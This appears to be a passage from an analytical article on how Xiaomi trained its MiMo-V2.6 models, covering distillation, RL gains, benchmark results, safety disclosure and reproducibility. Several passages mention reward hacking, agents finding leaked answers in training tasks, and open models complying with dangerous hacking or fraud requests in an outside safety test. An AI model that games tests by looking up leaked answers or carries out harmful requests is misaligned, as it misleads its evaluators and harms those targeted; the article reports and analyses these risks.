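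Even a well-matched teacher passes on its faults, because the objective rewards the student for agreeing with the teacher, whether or not the work succeeds. A teacher that makes unneeded edits, or looks for published fixes instead of diagnosing a bug, will assign high probabilities to the same behaviour in the student. In V2-Flash, Xiaomi could add the ordinary RL advantage to the teacher's score, which gave the student some incentive to depart from the teacher when it was wrong. That correction needs a grader, so it isn't available for skills that no automatic test can check, where it is most needed.

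For those tasks, the student is unlikely to get much better than the demonstrations used to train its teacher. V2-Flash did beat its RL-trained teachers on several tests, but by less than 2 points. Ma and colleagues got further by training new teachers from the distilled student and distilling again, which raised the normalised score from 0.937 to 0.986. But they used RL to improve the new teachers, so this cycle also requires tasks that can be graded. MOPD2 spreads skills that some model already has, which is less ambitious than the "self-improvement" in the report's title.

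### Did it work, and do the released weights include it?

Xiaomi reports no test of the models immediately before and after MOPD2. The nearest thing is DeepSWE, for which *MiMo-V2.6* gives a score at the end of RL and another in its final results:

| Model | End of RL | Final results | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 72.6 | 71.9 | −0.7 |
| Flash | 65.7 | 67.9 | +2.2 |

Both differences are small enough to be chance, since scores also moved up and down between checkpoints during RL. At most, the figures are evidence that the last round did no serious damage to programming ability. They don't measure the skills it was meant to add. The final results cover programming, general office and computer work, security and visual coding. No test is devoted to game development or embodied intelligence, so it is unknown whether MOPD2 taught the models anything in those domains.

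The "-RL" suffix in Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection doesn't show whether the released weights include this last round. The suffix could mean a finished model rather than a base model, and Xiaomi was already describing MOPD2 as part of V2.6 when 郑佳美 wrote about it two days after the release.

However, stronger evidence suggests that the first weights had not been through distillation. ModelIndex.ai lists MiMo-V2.6-Flash-MOPD separately, and Pro was released soon after its RL run. Xiaomi also used the "RL" suffix literally in 2025, when MiMo-7B-RL was the version trained by RL.

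The "-RL" weights most likely contain pre-training, mid-training, fine-tuning and the 30 steps of RL, but not MOPD2. If so, the final scores in *MiMo-V2.6* come from somewhat different models than the ones released on 21 September. The two sets of DeepSWE scores are too close to confirm or rule this out. Comparing the two versions of Flash on open-ended work, which Xiaomi did not do in the report, would be more useful.

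## How much did the models improve, and do outside tests agree?

Xiaomi measured both models repeatedly during training. Both improved on the kinds of tasks in their training batches and on tests they had not trained on. The finished models' scores show how MiMo compares with its competitors, but they don't isolate the effect of RL because they also reflect everything Xiaomi did before and after the 30 RL steps.

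### Gains during the 30 steps

新智元 reports that the average pass rate on the training tasks rose by 25 per cent for Flash and 12 per cent for Pro. These are relative increases, so a 25 per cent rise would take a pass rate of 50 per cent to 62.5 per cent. The starting rates are unpublished. Each training step also uses a new batch of tasks, so an easier batch can raise the pass rate even if the model has learned nothing.

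DeepSWE v1.1 avoids that problem because its tasks stay the same. It sets long programming jobs that its makers describe as original, so there should be no published fix for an agent to look up. Xiaomi ran it on checkpoints saved during training, with three attempts at each task, and averaged the results:

| | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before RL | 48.7% | 58.4% |
| Pass rate after step 30 | 65.7% | 72.6% |
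| Gain in percentage points | 17.0 | 14.2 |
| Gain relative to the start | 35% | 24% |
| Share of failures eliminated | 33% | 34% |

The pass rates come from *MiMo-V2.6*. (新智元 gives Flash's starting score as 48.8.)

Both models improved more on DeepSWE than on their training tasks, relative to where they started. If they had mainly learned the peculiarities of the training tasks, they would probably have improved more on those tasks instead. The comparison is loose, because the training tasks also covered office work, design and security, where progress may have been slower. But the result still suggests that the programming skills carried over.

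However, the team had already used DeepSWE in earlier experiments, including the comparison of training with and without the grader, so they could have chosen methods that happen to suit this benchmark.

*MiMo-V2.6* also plots scores in three other domains. AutomationBench, a public test, asks an agent to coordinate work across several business programs. The other two tests are Xiaomi's own. MiMo Visual Coding covers building web pages, and MiMo Cyber Bench covers reproducing security flaws. Both models ended with higher scores than they began with on all three tests, though scores dipped between some checkpoints. Outsiders can't easily check the two in-house tests, which probably resemble the training tasks more closely than a public test does.

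Results for the small 9B model suggest that RL helps more on benchmarks that resemble the training tasks. It added an average of 10.2 points on the four in-house benchmarks, which follow the same distributions as those tasks, and 5.9 on the seven public ones. The largest in-house gain was in security, from 31.3 to 47.0, while the AutomationBench score rose only from 30.3 to 33.1.

### Why did the smaller model gain more?

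Flash gained nearly three points more than Pro on DeepSWE, but it started out failing more often, on 51.3 per cent of attempts compared with 41.6 per cent for Pro. RL cut each model's failure rate by about a third, so by this measure the two improved about equally.

The grader may have helped Flash a little more than Pro. The same checkpoint of Pro ranked both models' attempts, so Flash learned from the judgements of a stronger model, while Pro learned from those of an earlier version of itself. Xiaomi hasn't tested this, and it isn't needed to explain the equal reduction in failures.

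Each point gained on DeepSWE cost about $50,000 of RL for Flash and $185,000 for Pro. After RL, Flash scored 7 points higher than Pro had before RL. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do better to train a smaller model for longer, at least for this kind of work.

### Had the gains run out by step 30?

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that both models' DeepSWE scores rose steadily with the money spent. That suggests neither run had clearly stalled, but scores fluctuated between checkpoints, so a plateau over the last few steps would be hard to tell from an ordinary dip. In the smaller Flash experiment with the grader, the gains in pass rate lasted through step 52, which is weak evidence that 30 steps was not the limit.

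Score gains would shrink even if the models kept learning at the same rate. If another 30 steps eliminated a third of Pro's remaining failures, its score would rise from 72.6 to about 82, a gain of 9 points instead of 14. Later steps also cost more than early ones, so each additional point would become more expensive well before the models stopped learning.

Some of the improvement came from the models working longer. The number of tokens they used on DeepSWE, AutomationBench and MiMo Visual Coding generally grew along with their scores. A longer attempt leaves more room for checking and second tries, but it costs the user more. Xiaomi doesn't report testing the checkpoints from before and after RL with the same token limit, which would show how much better the models became at using a given number of tokens.

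### Most of the improvement came before RL

V2.5-Pro, the model Pro replaced, scored 19.0 on DeepSWE in Xiaomi's final comparison. Pro scored 58.4 before its first RL step, 72.6 after its last, and 71.9 in the final results. About three quarters of the improvement from V2.5-Pro to Pro therefore came before the RL run that Xiaomi publicised.

The calculation is inexact because Xiaomi doesn't say which harness it used for these scores, and an unsuitable one could have lowered V2.5-Pro's score. V2.5-Pro had also had its own post-training, but a 39-point difference is still too large to ignore. The new mid-training and fine-tuning apparently raised this score more than the 30 steps of RL did, although 新智元 credits the jump to a revolution in post-training with an unchanged pre-trained base.

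The small model shows a similar pattern. Fine-tuning on material generated by MiMo raised its scores by an average of 16.2 points across the 11 tests, and RL then added 7.5. On AutomationBench, fine-tuning added 25.3 points and RL added 2.8. RL contributed more than fine-tuning in three tests, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests complex command-line tasks. Fine-tuning raised the Terminal-Bench score from 27.0 to 37.1, and RL then raised it to 52.8.

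ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026), a summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of "illegal distillation", meaning using Claude to train its own models. Anthropic is a competitor, and the accusation alone doesn't show how much any such training contributed. If the accusation is correct, some of the ability Pro had before its RL run came from Claude.

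### The finished models against closed ones

Xiaomi's final comparison includes three closed models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a selection of the results, in per cent or points out of 100:

| Test | Task | V2.5-Pro | Flash | Pro | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long programming jobs | 19.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 74.0 (Opus 5) |
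| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation | 12.5 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 37.0 (Opus 5) |
| AutomationBench | Coordinate business software | 16.0 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 50.3 (Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 65.2 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 89.1 (Opus 5) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs, newer set | 1.5 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 49.0 (Opus 5) |
| ExploitGym | Turn a security flaw into a working attack | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
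| ExploitBench | Progress through the stages of an attack | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| MiMo Visual Coding (in-house) | Build web pages | – | 71.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

Xiaomi calls the results "comparable to that of frontier models across various domains", which is fair for office work and much of the programming. In the 15 tests with scores for closed models, Pro beat every closed model listed in two and tied for first in another. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol in eight of the 15.

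Pro falls further behind Opus 5 on the hardest tests. The two are level on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the leading models have little room left to improve, but Pro is 14 points behind on version 4.0, 10.5 behind on ProgramBench and 30.6 behind on ExploitBench. Flash nearly matches Pro on most office and programming tests, but gets only about a third of Pro's score on ExploitGym and half on ExploitBench. Model size seems to matter most for attacks that take several difficult steps.

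Pro's 94.0 on CyberGym, the public test of reproducing known bugs, needs more caution because Xiaomi corrected what it considered flawed test environments, using the same method it had used to build its training tasks. The corrections may well be right, but they make the test more like the training and the score hard to compare with results from the original version. Flash scored slightly higher than Pro, at 95.1. On the in-house MiMo Cyber Bench, Xiaomi reports a score of 0.0 for V2.5-Pro, although that model scored 40.0 on CyberGym. Either the in-house tasks are much harder or something other than ability kept the older model from scoring.

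Xiaomi's choice of competitors also makes the result look slightly better. Its comparison does not include two newer closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were ahead of Opus 5 on the best-known outside ranking by the time MiMo-V2.6 was released.

### First place, for a while

That ranking is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 4.3 combined ten tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. Four cover office work and business documents, and two cover coding and command-line work. The other four cover difficult academic questions, research-level physics, long documents, and factual knowledge, with a penalty for made-up answers.

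Pro scored 46, which put it first among 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. The median was 18. The scores around it at release were close:

| Model | Index v4.3 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.8 | Closed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.7 | Closed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | Open |
| Grok 4.7 | 46 | Closed |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | Open |
| Kimi K3 | 44 | Open |
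| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | Open |

新智元 gives the scores of the three leaders, TechNode gives those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and Franzen gives those of Grok and DeepSeek. The index supports Xiaomi's claim that Pro was the top open model, but its one-point lead over GLM-5.3 is too small to be strong evidence. The seven-point gap to the best closed model is more informative. It is more consistent with Pro's results on the hard tests in Xiaomi's table than with its results on the tests where it matched the closed models.

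Other outside results in the first weeks were also good. On 15 October, Xiaomi announced three more first places among open models in rankings by Artificial Analysis and Arena, a company that ranks models partly by users' votes. One was on FrontierCode 1.1, where Pro scored 45 per cent. FrontierCode tests both whether the code works and whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. This result matters more than another pass-or-fail score because Xiaomi designed its grader to get the models to write code that maintainers would merge, although the score doesn't measure how much the grader contributed.

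Pro also scored 56 on the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched with Nvidia, IBM and other companies to measure how well agents find and fix security flaws. The third first-place ranking was in Agent Arena, which is based on people's real sessions with agents.

Outside voters broadly confirmed Xiaomi's in-house results in design. On Design Arena, Pro ranked fourth overall for websites, ahead of Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to 新智元. It ranked sixth for web applications and eighth for design by chat. Another open model ranked above it in each of the three categories.

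Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, the main ranking, on 27 October. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score. For the first time, tests with private questions or answers make up most of the weight (60 per cent), which makes it harder for developers to train towards them. The new version adds FrontierCode 2.0 and a set of scientific research tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Pro had two of its best results, as legacy tests.

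On version 5, the best models with downloadable weights were GLM-5.3 and an October update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both at 32. If Artificial Analysis ran MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the model scored at most 32, at least 26 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. The two versions use different scales, so a fall from 46 to 32 or less wouldn't mean that the model had got worse. But MiMo was only a point ahead of GLM-5.3 in September, and the change of tests was enough to end MiMo's lead.

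Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 on version 5, a much stronger result than MiMo's 46 on version 4.3. Its weights were not yet public at the time. 杨 (2026) reported in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that Moonshot planned to release them by 4 November, and Arena counted the model as open-weight in early December. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67 per cent. Xiaomi reports 34.9 per cent for MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same test, though differences in the harness may explain part of the gap. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was thus the leading open model for some weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it.

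The new version also widened the gap between open and closed models in general, from 3 points to 12. This may be because developers of open models trained too closely to the older public tests, or because the new tests require different skills. Most open models scored below 10 per cent on the scientific tasks, and Xiaomi's RL mixture had no science domain.

### Does "towards self-improvement" describe the training?

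According to 新智元, Xiaomi uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean the RL cycle itself, in which each improved version of the model generates better attempts to learn from. By that definition, any successful RL run is self-improvement, including the training of small mathematics models with GRPO in 2024.

"Recursive" usually means something stronger, that a better model becomes better at producing the next one. Some parts of V2.6 suggest this. Agents wrote tasks and tests, other agents audited them and searched for shortcuts, and MiMo rewrote its own faulty reasoning for use in mid-training. A MiMo checkpoint graded coding attempts. Xiaomi also used MiMo to generate the material that made its 9B model so much stronger, which shows that MiMo's output can improve a weaker model.

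The grader was a checkpoint from before RL and stayed the same for all 30 steps, so nothing the model learned during the run improved the grading. People chose the domains and their shares, the five criteria for good code, the learning rule and the limits on old data. They also diagnosed the drifting router and restarted the runs after failures. The mixed run needed less human work for each kind of task than a set of separate runs, but it automated only parts of the process, and people still directed it.

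Xiaomi could test the stronger claim by running the same RL twice from the same starting point and at the same cost, once with the old checkpoint writing and grading the tasks and once with the finished V2.6-Pro. If the second run produced a better model, the improvement in V2.6-Pro would have made the training better. A third run, with that better model writing and grading the tasks, would show whether the benefit continued or faded. The code-only experiments used batches a twelfth the size of the full ones, so Xiaomi could afford a small version of this experiment. It would have to compare the resulting models on tests that no MiMo model had written or graded.

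It would be better still if the model found an improvement to the training method, such as the frozen router, and the change held up in a controlled run. Xiaomi has reported work that comes closer to this in other settings. Franzen describes HarnessX, a Xiaomi research framework that allows the harness around a model (its prompts, memory and tools) to be rewritten. Letting the harness evolve raised scores by an average of 14.5 percentage points over 15 combinations of model and test. This improves the system in use but doesn't change the model's parameters.

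Pro has also done some research outside AI. Xiaomi's materials team had it design compounds to remove PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants, from water. 新智元 reports that Pro reviewed papers and patents, proposed structures, and set up the simulations to test them. The team says this cut a month's work to two or three days. In simulation, two of the designs adsorbed PFAS a million to ten million times as well as the reference material. That result is so extreme that it needs a laboratory test. If the account is right, Pro can carry out several stages of a research project, which recursive self-improvement would require. To demonstrate recursive self-improvement itself, Pro would have to improve the training of its own successor.

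### What safety testing does Xiaomi disclose?

*MiMo-V2.6* has no section on safety. It reports no test of whether the models refuse harmful requests and no assessment of how much they could help an attacker. The closest material concerns reward hacking, which is a separate problem because a model can carry out a harmful task without cheating.

The omission matters because the security scores rose so much. From V2.5-Pro to V2.6-Pro, the ExploitBench score rose from 16.6 to 47.9, and the score on SEC Bench Pro, where agents must reproduce complex flaws from bug reports, rose from 17.7 to 66.3. Xiaomi presents these figures only as achievements. The same skills help defenders find and fix flaws, as the Cyber Index result suggests, and the closed models are considerably better at building attacks. But the provider of a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off an account. Once people have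 downloaded open weights, the developer can do neither, and users can train away any refusals.

RL may also have weakened any tendency the models had to refuse requests. Xiaomi describes tasks that reward the model for completing work, including thousands of turns with tools, but none that reward it for declining. The undescribed 3 per cent of "context following" could include tasks that do. Comparing refusals before and after RL would show whether they declined, but Xiaomi hasn't released the pre-RL checkpoint.

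Arena's first safety ranking of agents, published on 3 December, shows why this deserves testing. Arena tested 15 open-weight models on 735 dangerous requests from real conversations, involving hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. Each model received each request five times in a sandbox without network access. On average, the models complied in about 15 per cent of runs. They complied at least once in five tries with 28.8 per cent of the requests. Individual models' rates ranged from 3.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2 per cent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

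Models that began by calling a tool complied in 26.9 per cent of runs, while those that began with text complied in 2.1 per cent. Calling a tool first may not cause compliance, since a model that is going to comply anyway has more reason to call one. The pattern is still worrying for models trained as heavily on tool use as MiMo. In 29.5 per cent of cases, a model acted before it finally refused, so checking only the last reply would miss some of the harm.

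Press coverage of the ranking gives no result for MiMo. Artificial Analysis published another outside test two days earlier, in *Toward a safer future* (2026). It combines four public evaluations with a new one that uses common tricks to try to get around refusals, and it also checks that models still answer harmless requests. Because Pro and Flash are open, independent researchers can run such tests without Xiaomi's permission and repeat them after fine-tuning to see how easily it removes the refusals.

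## Can an outside team repeat the training?

An outside team can repeat a small version of the training, using a 9-billion-parameter model and about 7,000 tasks. It can't repeat the runs that produced Pro and Flash, even with enough money, because Xiaomi has not released the checkpoints those runs started from.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes a suite that includes the model MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, the tasks, a framework that runs the whole RL cycle, and a set of mini-harnesses.

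### How much of the training is in the suite?

This table compares the number of released tasks with the number each full run used. The second column is derived from the domain shares and counts a task each time the run used it.

| Domain | Full run | Released | Ratio | Grader for the released tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | about 32,000 | about 3,000 | 9% | Tests |
| Visual design | about 6,100 | about 2,000 | 33% | Visual grading |
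| General work | about 5,600 | about 1,000 | 18% | Checklist |
| Security | about 1,900 | about 1,000 | 53% | Fixed rule |
| Context following | about 1,400 | none | 0% | – |
| Total | about 47,000 | about 7,000 | 15% | |

The true share is higher than 15 per cent if the runs repeated many tasks, and lower if they didn't use some of the released tasks. Programming has the lowest coverage of the four released domains. Xiaomi had already built over 100,000 checkable coding tasks for V2-Flash, according to the model card *MiMo V2 Flash*, and the 3,000 released ones are about 3 per cent of that number.

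The suite also has a smaller share of programming tasks than the full runs (43 per cent, compared with 68 per cent) and a larger share of security tasks (14 per cent, compared with 4 per cent). To match Xiaomi's proportions, a team could keep all 3,000 programming tasks and use only about 570 of the design tasks, 530 of the office tasks and 180 of the security tasks. The suite's design tasks are all web development, while those in the full runs also included games, slides and 3D scenes.

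Tests and fixed rules grade about 4,000 tasks and should give the same reward on anyone's computers. The office checklists and part of the visual grading need a language model as judge. Another team could use Flash in place of Xiaomi's unreleased judge, but would first have to check how much the switch changes the scores. The suite's extra 1,000 music tasks are even harder to use because the technical report doesn't describe how Xiaomi graded them.

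Xiaomi calls its framework "end-to-end" but doesn't say how much of the software from the large runs, such as the Sample Mixer, it includes. A team could instead connect the tasks to someone else's framework. LMSYS (2026), the group behind SGLang, describes one called Miles that runs many attempts at once, records each trajectory, and passes the grader's result to the training software. It works with several existing collections of environments and lets users add their own. Getting similar gains with independent code would also be better evidence than getting them by rerunning Xiaomi's.

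### Giving a small model a head start

Small models are cheap to train, but they fail so often at agent work that RL gets little training signal. Qwen3.5-9B, the Alibaba model that Xiaomi started with, solved only 5.7 per cent of the tasks in a small in-house security benchmark. If every task were equally hard, all 16 attempts in a group would fail about 39 per cent of the time (0.943¹⁶), and the software would discard those groups. The real share would be higher, because some tasks are much harder than others.

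Xiaomi therefore fine-tuned the model on 77.4 billion tokens of work generated by MiMo. The model learned to produce 27.2 billion of those tokens, and the rest served as context. This raised the security score to 31.3 per cent. By the same calculation, every attempt in a group would then fail only 0.2 per cent of the time. Xiaomi lists the fine-tuned model among its open resources but not the fine-tuning data, so outsiders can start from this model but can't repeat the fine-tuning on another model.

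### What RL added

Xiaomi used the released tasks to run GRPO separately on each domain, starting each run from this checkpoint. Each score in the last column comes from the model trained on the domain being tested. Asterisks mark Xiaomi's own tests.

| Domain | Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
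| | MiMo Code Bench (mini)* | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
| Security | MiMo Cyber Bench (mini)* | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| General work | AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| | Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| | OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| | JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| | MiMo General Bench (mini)* | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| Visual design | MiMo Visual Coding (mini)* | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
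| Music | In-house benchmark* | – | 45.7 | 52.5 |

Every score rose, which is unlikely to be luck, but some of the individual gains are small. The general-work tests allowed only one attempt per task. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, so its 2.8-point gain amounts to three more tasks solved. On Terminal-Bench, the gain was 14 more tasks out of 89, which chance would rarely produce.

The Terminal-Bench result is also the strangest in the table. The training tasks for general work consisted of knowledge work, but the largest gain on a public test came in command-line jobs. The model may have learned something general, such as checking its work before it stops, or it may have learned to avoid a simple problem, such as running out of time, that had made it fail many tasks. Reading its failed attempts from before and after RL would probably show which explanation is right, but an outside team would first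 have to train its own RL version.

Outsiders can rerun the seven public tests, which cover only programming and general work. For security and web design, they must rely on Xiaomi's own report of the gains. They could keep some of the released tasks out of training and use them as a test, but the results would not be directly comparable with Xiaomi's scores.

Xiaomi also leaves out most of what a team would need to match the training. It doesn't report the number of steps, batch size, learning rate, hardware or cost of any 9B run, and its public log covers Pro and Flash, not the 9B runs. Configuration files in the framework could supply some of these details. Without those details, a team that got a smaller gain wouldn't know whether Xiaomi's result was fragile or its own run was too short.

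### One model in seven harnesses

The programming results above come from training in a single harness. This table gives the 9B model's scores before and after the separate run in four mini-harnesses:

| Harness | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | MiMo Code Bench (mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-harness 1 | 61.7 → 67.9 | 45.2 → 48.5 | 53.2 → 62.5 |
| Mini-harness 2 | 63.9 → 65.1 | 46.6 → 46.9 | 56.7 → 64.5 |
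| Mini-harness 3 | 61.7 → 66.6 | 45.1 → 47.6 | 51.5 → 57.0 |
| Mini-harness 4 | 63.1 → 67.2 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 56.3 → 63.3 |
| Codex (not in training) | 58.5 → 61.1 | 40.3 → 42.6 | 46.0 → 50.7 |
| Claude Code (not in training) | 61.7 → 65.3 | 42.2 → 43.1 | 51.2 → 53.0 |
| mini-swe-agent (not in training) | 65.3 → 66.7 | 45.6 → 48.4 | 56.8 → 62.0 |

On SWE-bench Pro, the average gain was about 2 points in both familiar and unfamiliar harnesses. On the in-house benchmark, it was 7.4 points in familiar harnesses but only 3.9 in unfamiliar ones, so about half of the improvement carried over.

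It is still unclear whether training in four harnesses was better than training in one. Xiaomi has a model trained in one harness, but reports only one score for it on each programming test. On each test, that model gained about a point more than the multi-harness model did on average across the harnesses it was trained in. If the single-harness model did clearly worse in Codex and Claude Code, training in four harnesses would have been worth the slightly smaller gain. An outside team could find out with two training runs.

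### What would a rerun cost?

Flash cost $1.13 per attempt and uses 15 billion parameters for each token. The 9B model uses 9 billion, so if cost is proportional to parameters used, an attempt would cost roughly $0.68. At that rate, sixteen attempts at each of the 3,000 programming tasks would cost about $33,000.

At the $5.20 to $7.80 per GPU-hour that Xiaomi's figures seem to imply, that amount would cover 4,200 to 6,300 GPU-hours, or three to five weeks on a server with eight chips. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Universities can often get chips for less, and a small model's attempts may be shorter, but few university groups have software as efficient as Xiaomi's. Memory is less of a problem, because ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 144 gigabytes for this model, and eight 80-gigabyte chips have 640 gigabytes.

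A trial with 500 tasks and eight attempts at each would cost under $3,000. It would show whether the software works and whether scores start to rise, but it would not be enough to compare two training methods, because RL results can differ between runs with identical settings. Xiaomi reports no repeat runs for the 9B model. Three full passes through the programming tasks with each of two methods would cost about $200,000, so most groups would have to use fewer tasks.

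### Experiments that Xiaomi didn't report

An outside team would have to add the quality grader to test it on the 9B model, because Xiaomi describes the 9B runs as GRPO baselines and lists only tests as the grader for programming. Dong and colleagues published the five criteria and the discount factors, so the team would mainly have to write the grader's instructions and choose a model to follow them.

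The most useful comparison would include a run that simply gives more credit to the smallest passing patch. Software maintainers should judge the patches without knowing which run produced them. A negative result would need careful interpretation, because the 9B model may not start producing the overlong attempts that ended Flash's ungraded run.

A team could also use the suite to test "You Only RL Once". It could train one 9B model on all four domains together and compare it with four separate specialists, giving both approaches the same total number of attempts. It could then distill the specialists into one student, which would repeat Ma and colleagues' June comparison on the kinds of task that V2.6 combined. Leaving out one domain at a time would show which ones help the others. For example, if programming scores fell without the security tasks, the two domains would have skills in common.

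The team should start any of these experiments by searching the programming tasks for the leaked answers that Vals AI reported. Otherwise, a training method that makes the model explore more could score higher only because the model finds those answers more often. The team could then record every command that searches the project's history, including those that find nothing. Counting these commands at each training step would show whether attempts to cheat become more common.

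### What remains out of reach

A full-scale run needs thousands of GPUs and, for Pro, about $2.6 million. Even a well-funded team couldn't repeat the training, because it would lack the pre-RL checkpoint, most of the tasks and the grading agent. Xiaomi itself couldn't repeat its run exactly, since the contents of each batch depended on which attempts finished first.

Qwen3.5-9B can't replace Pro in every experiment because it has no experts or router. A team can't use it to test whether freezing the router helps or how uneven work between experts affects training. They could study both questions on a small mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that model hasn't had the MiMo fine-tuning.

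Batch size is another difficulty. Xiaomi's main claim is about scale, and by the estimate above, 30 steps with 25,088 attempts each would cost about $510,000 even with the 9B model. A university group would have to use much smaller batches and see whether results improve as the batches grow. Any trend it found might not continue up to Xiaomi's batch size.

A well-funded laboratory could instead continue training Flash from its public weights to test whether the gains last beyond step 30. Ten more steps would cost about $380,000 at the pace of Flash's later steps. The laboratory would have to start from four-bit weights and supply most of the tasks itself, so if Flash failed to improve, there could be several causes.

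### Use so far, and other open releases

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 9B experiments or a paper about a model trained on the suite. The known outside work, the Vals AI finding, concerns the tasks rather than the training. Two months is a short time for experiments that could take weeks to run, and some groups may be using the suite without having published.

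V2-Flash gave outsiders less to work with. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* mentions only weights as open, including the drafter's, and the European Open Source AI Index found that the model's code repository contained only information about the report. V2.6 adds tasks, a training framework and a public log, but lacks the base weights released with V2-Flash.

DAPO, a 2025 project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a better standard for repeatability. Xiaomi's filter for all-pass and all-fail groups comes from it. The DAPO team released its training code and mathematics problems, and it started from a public Qwen base model. The experiment was also much simpler to repeat, because each attempt was a written solution to a mathematics problem and the grader only compared the final answer with the correct one. Users of Xiaomi's suite have to run thousands of containers and, for many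 of the tasks, a second model as judge.
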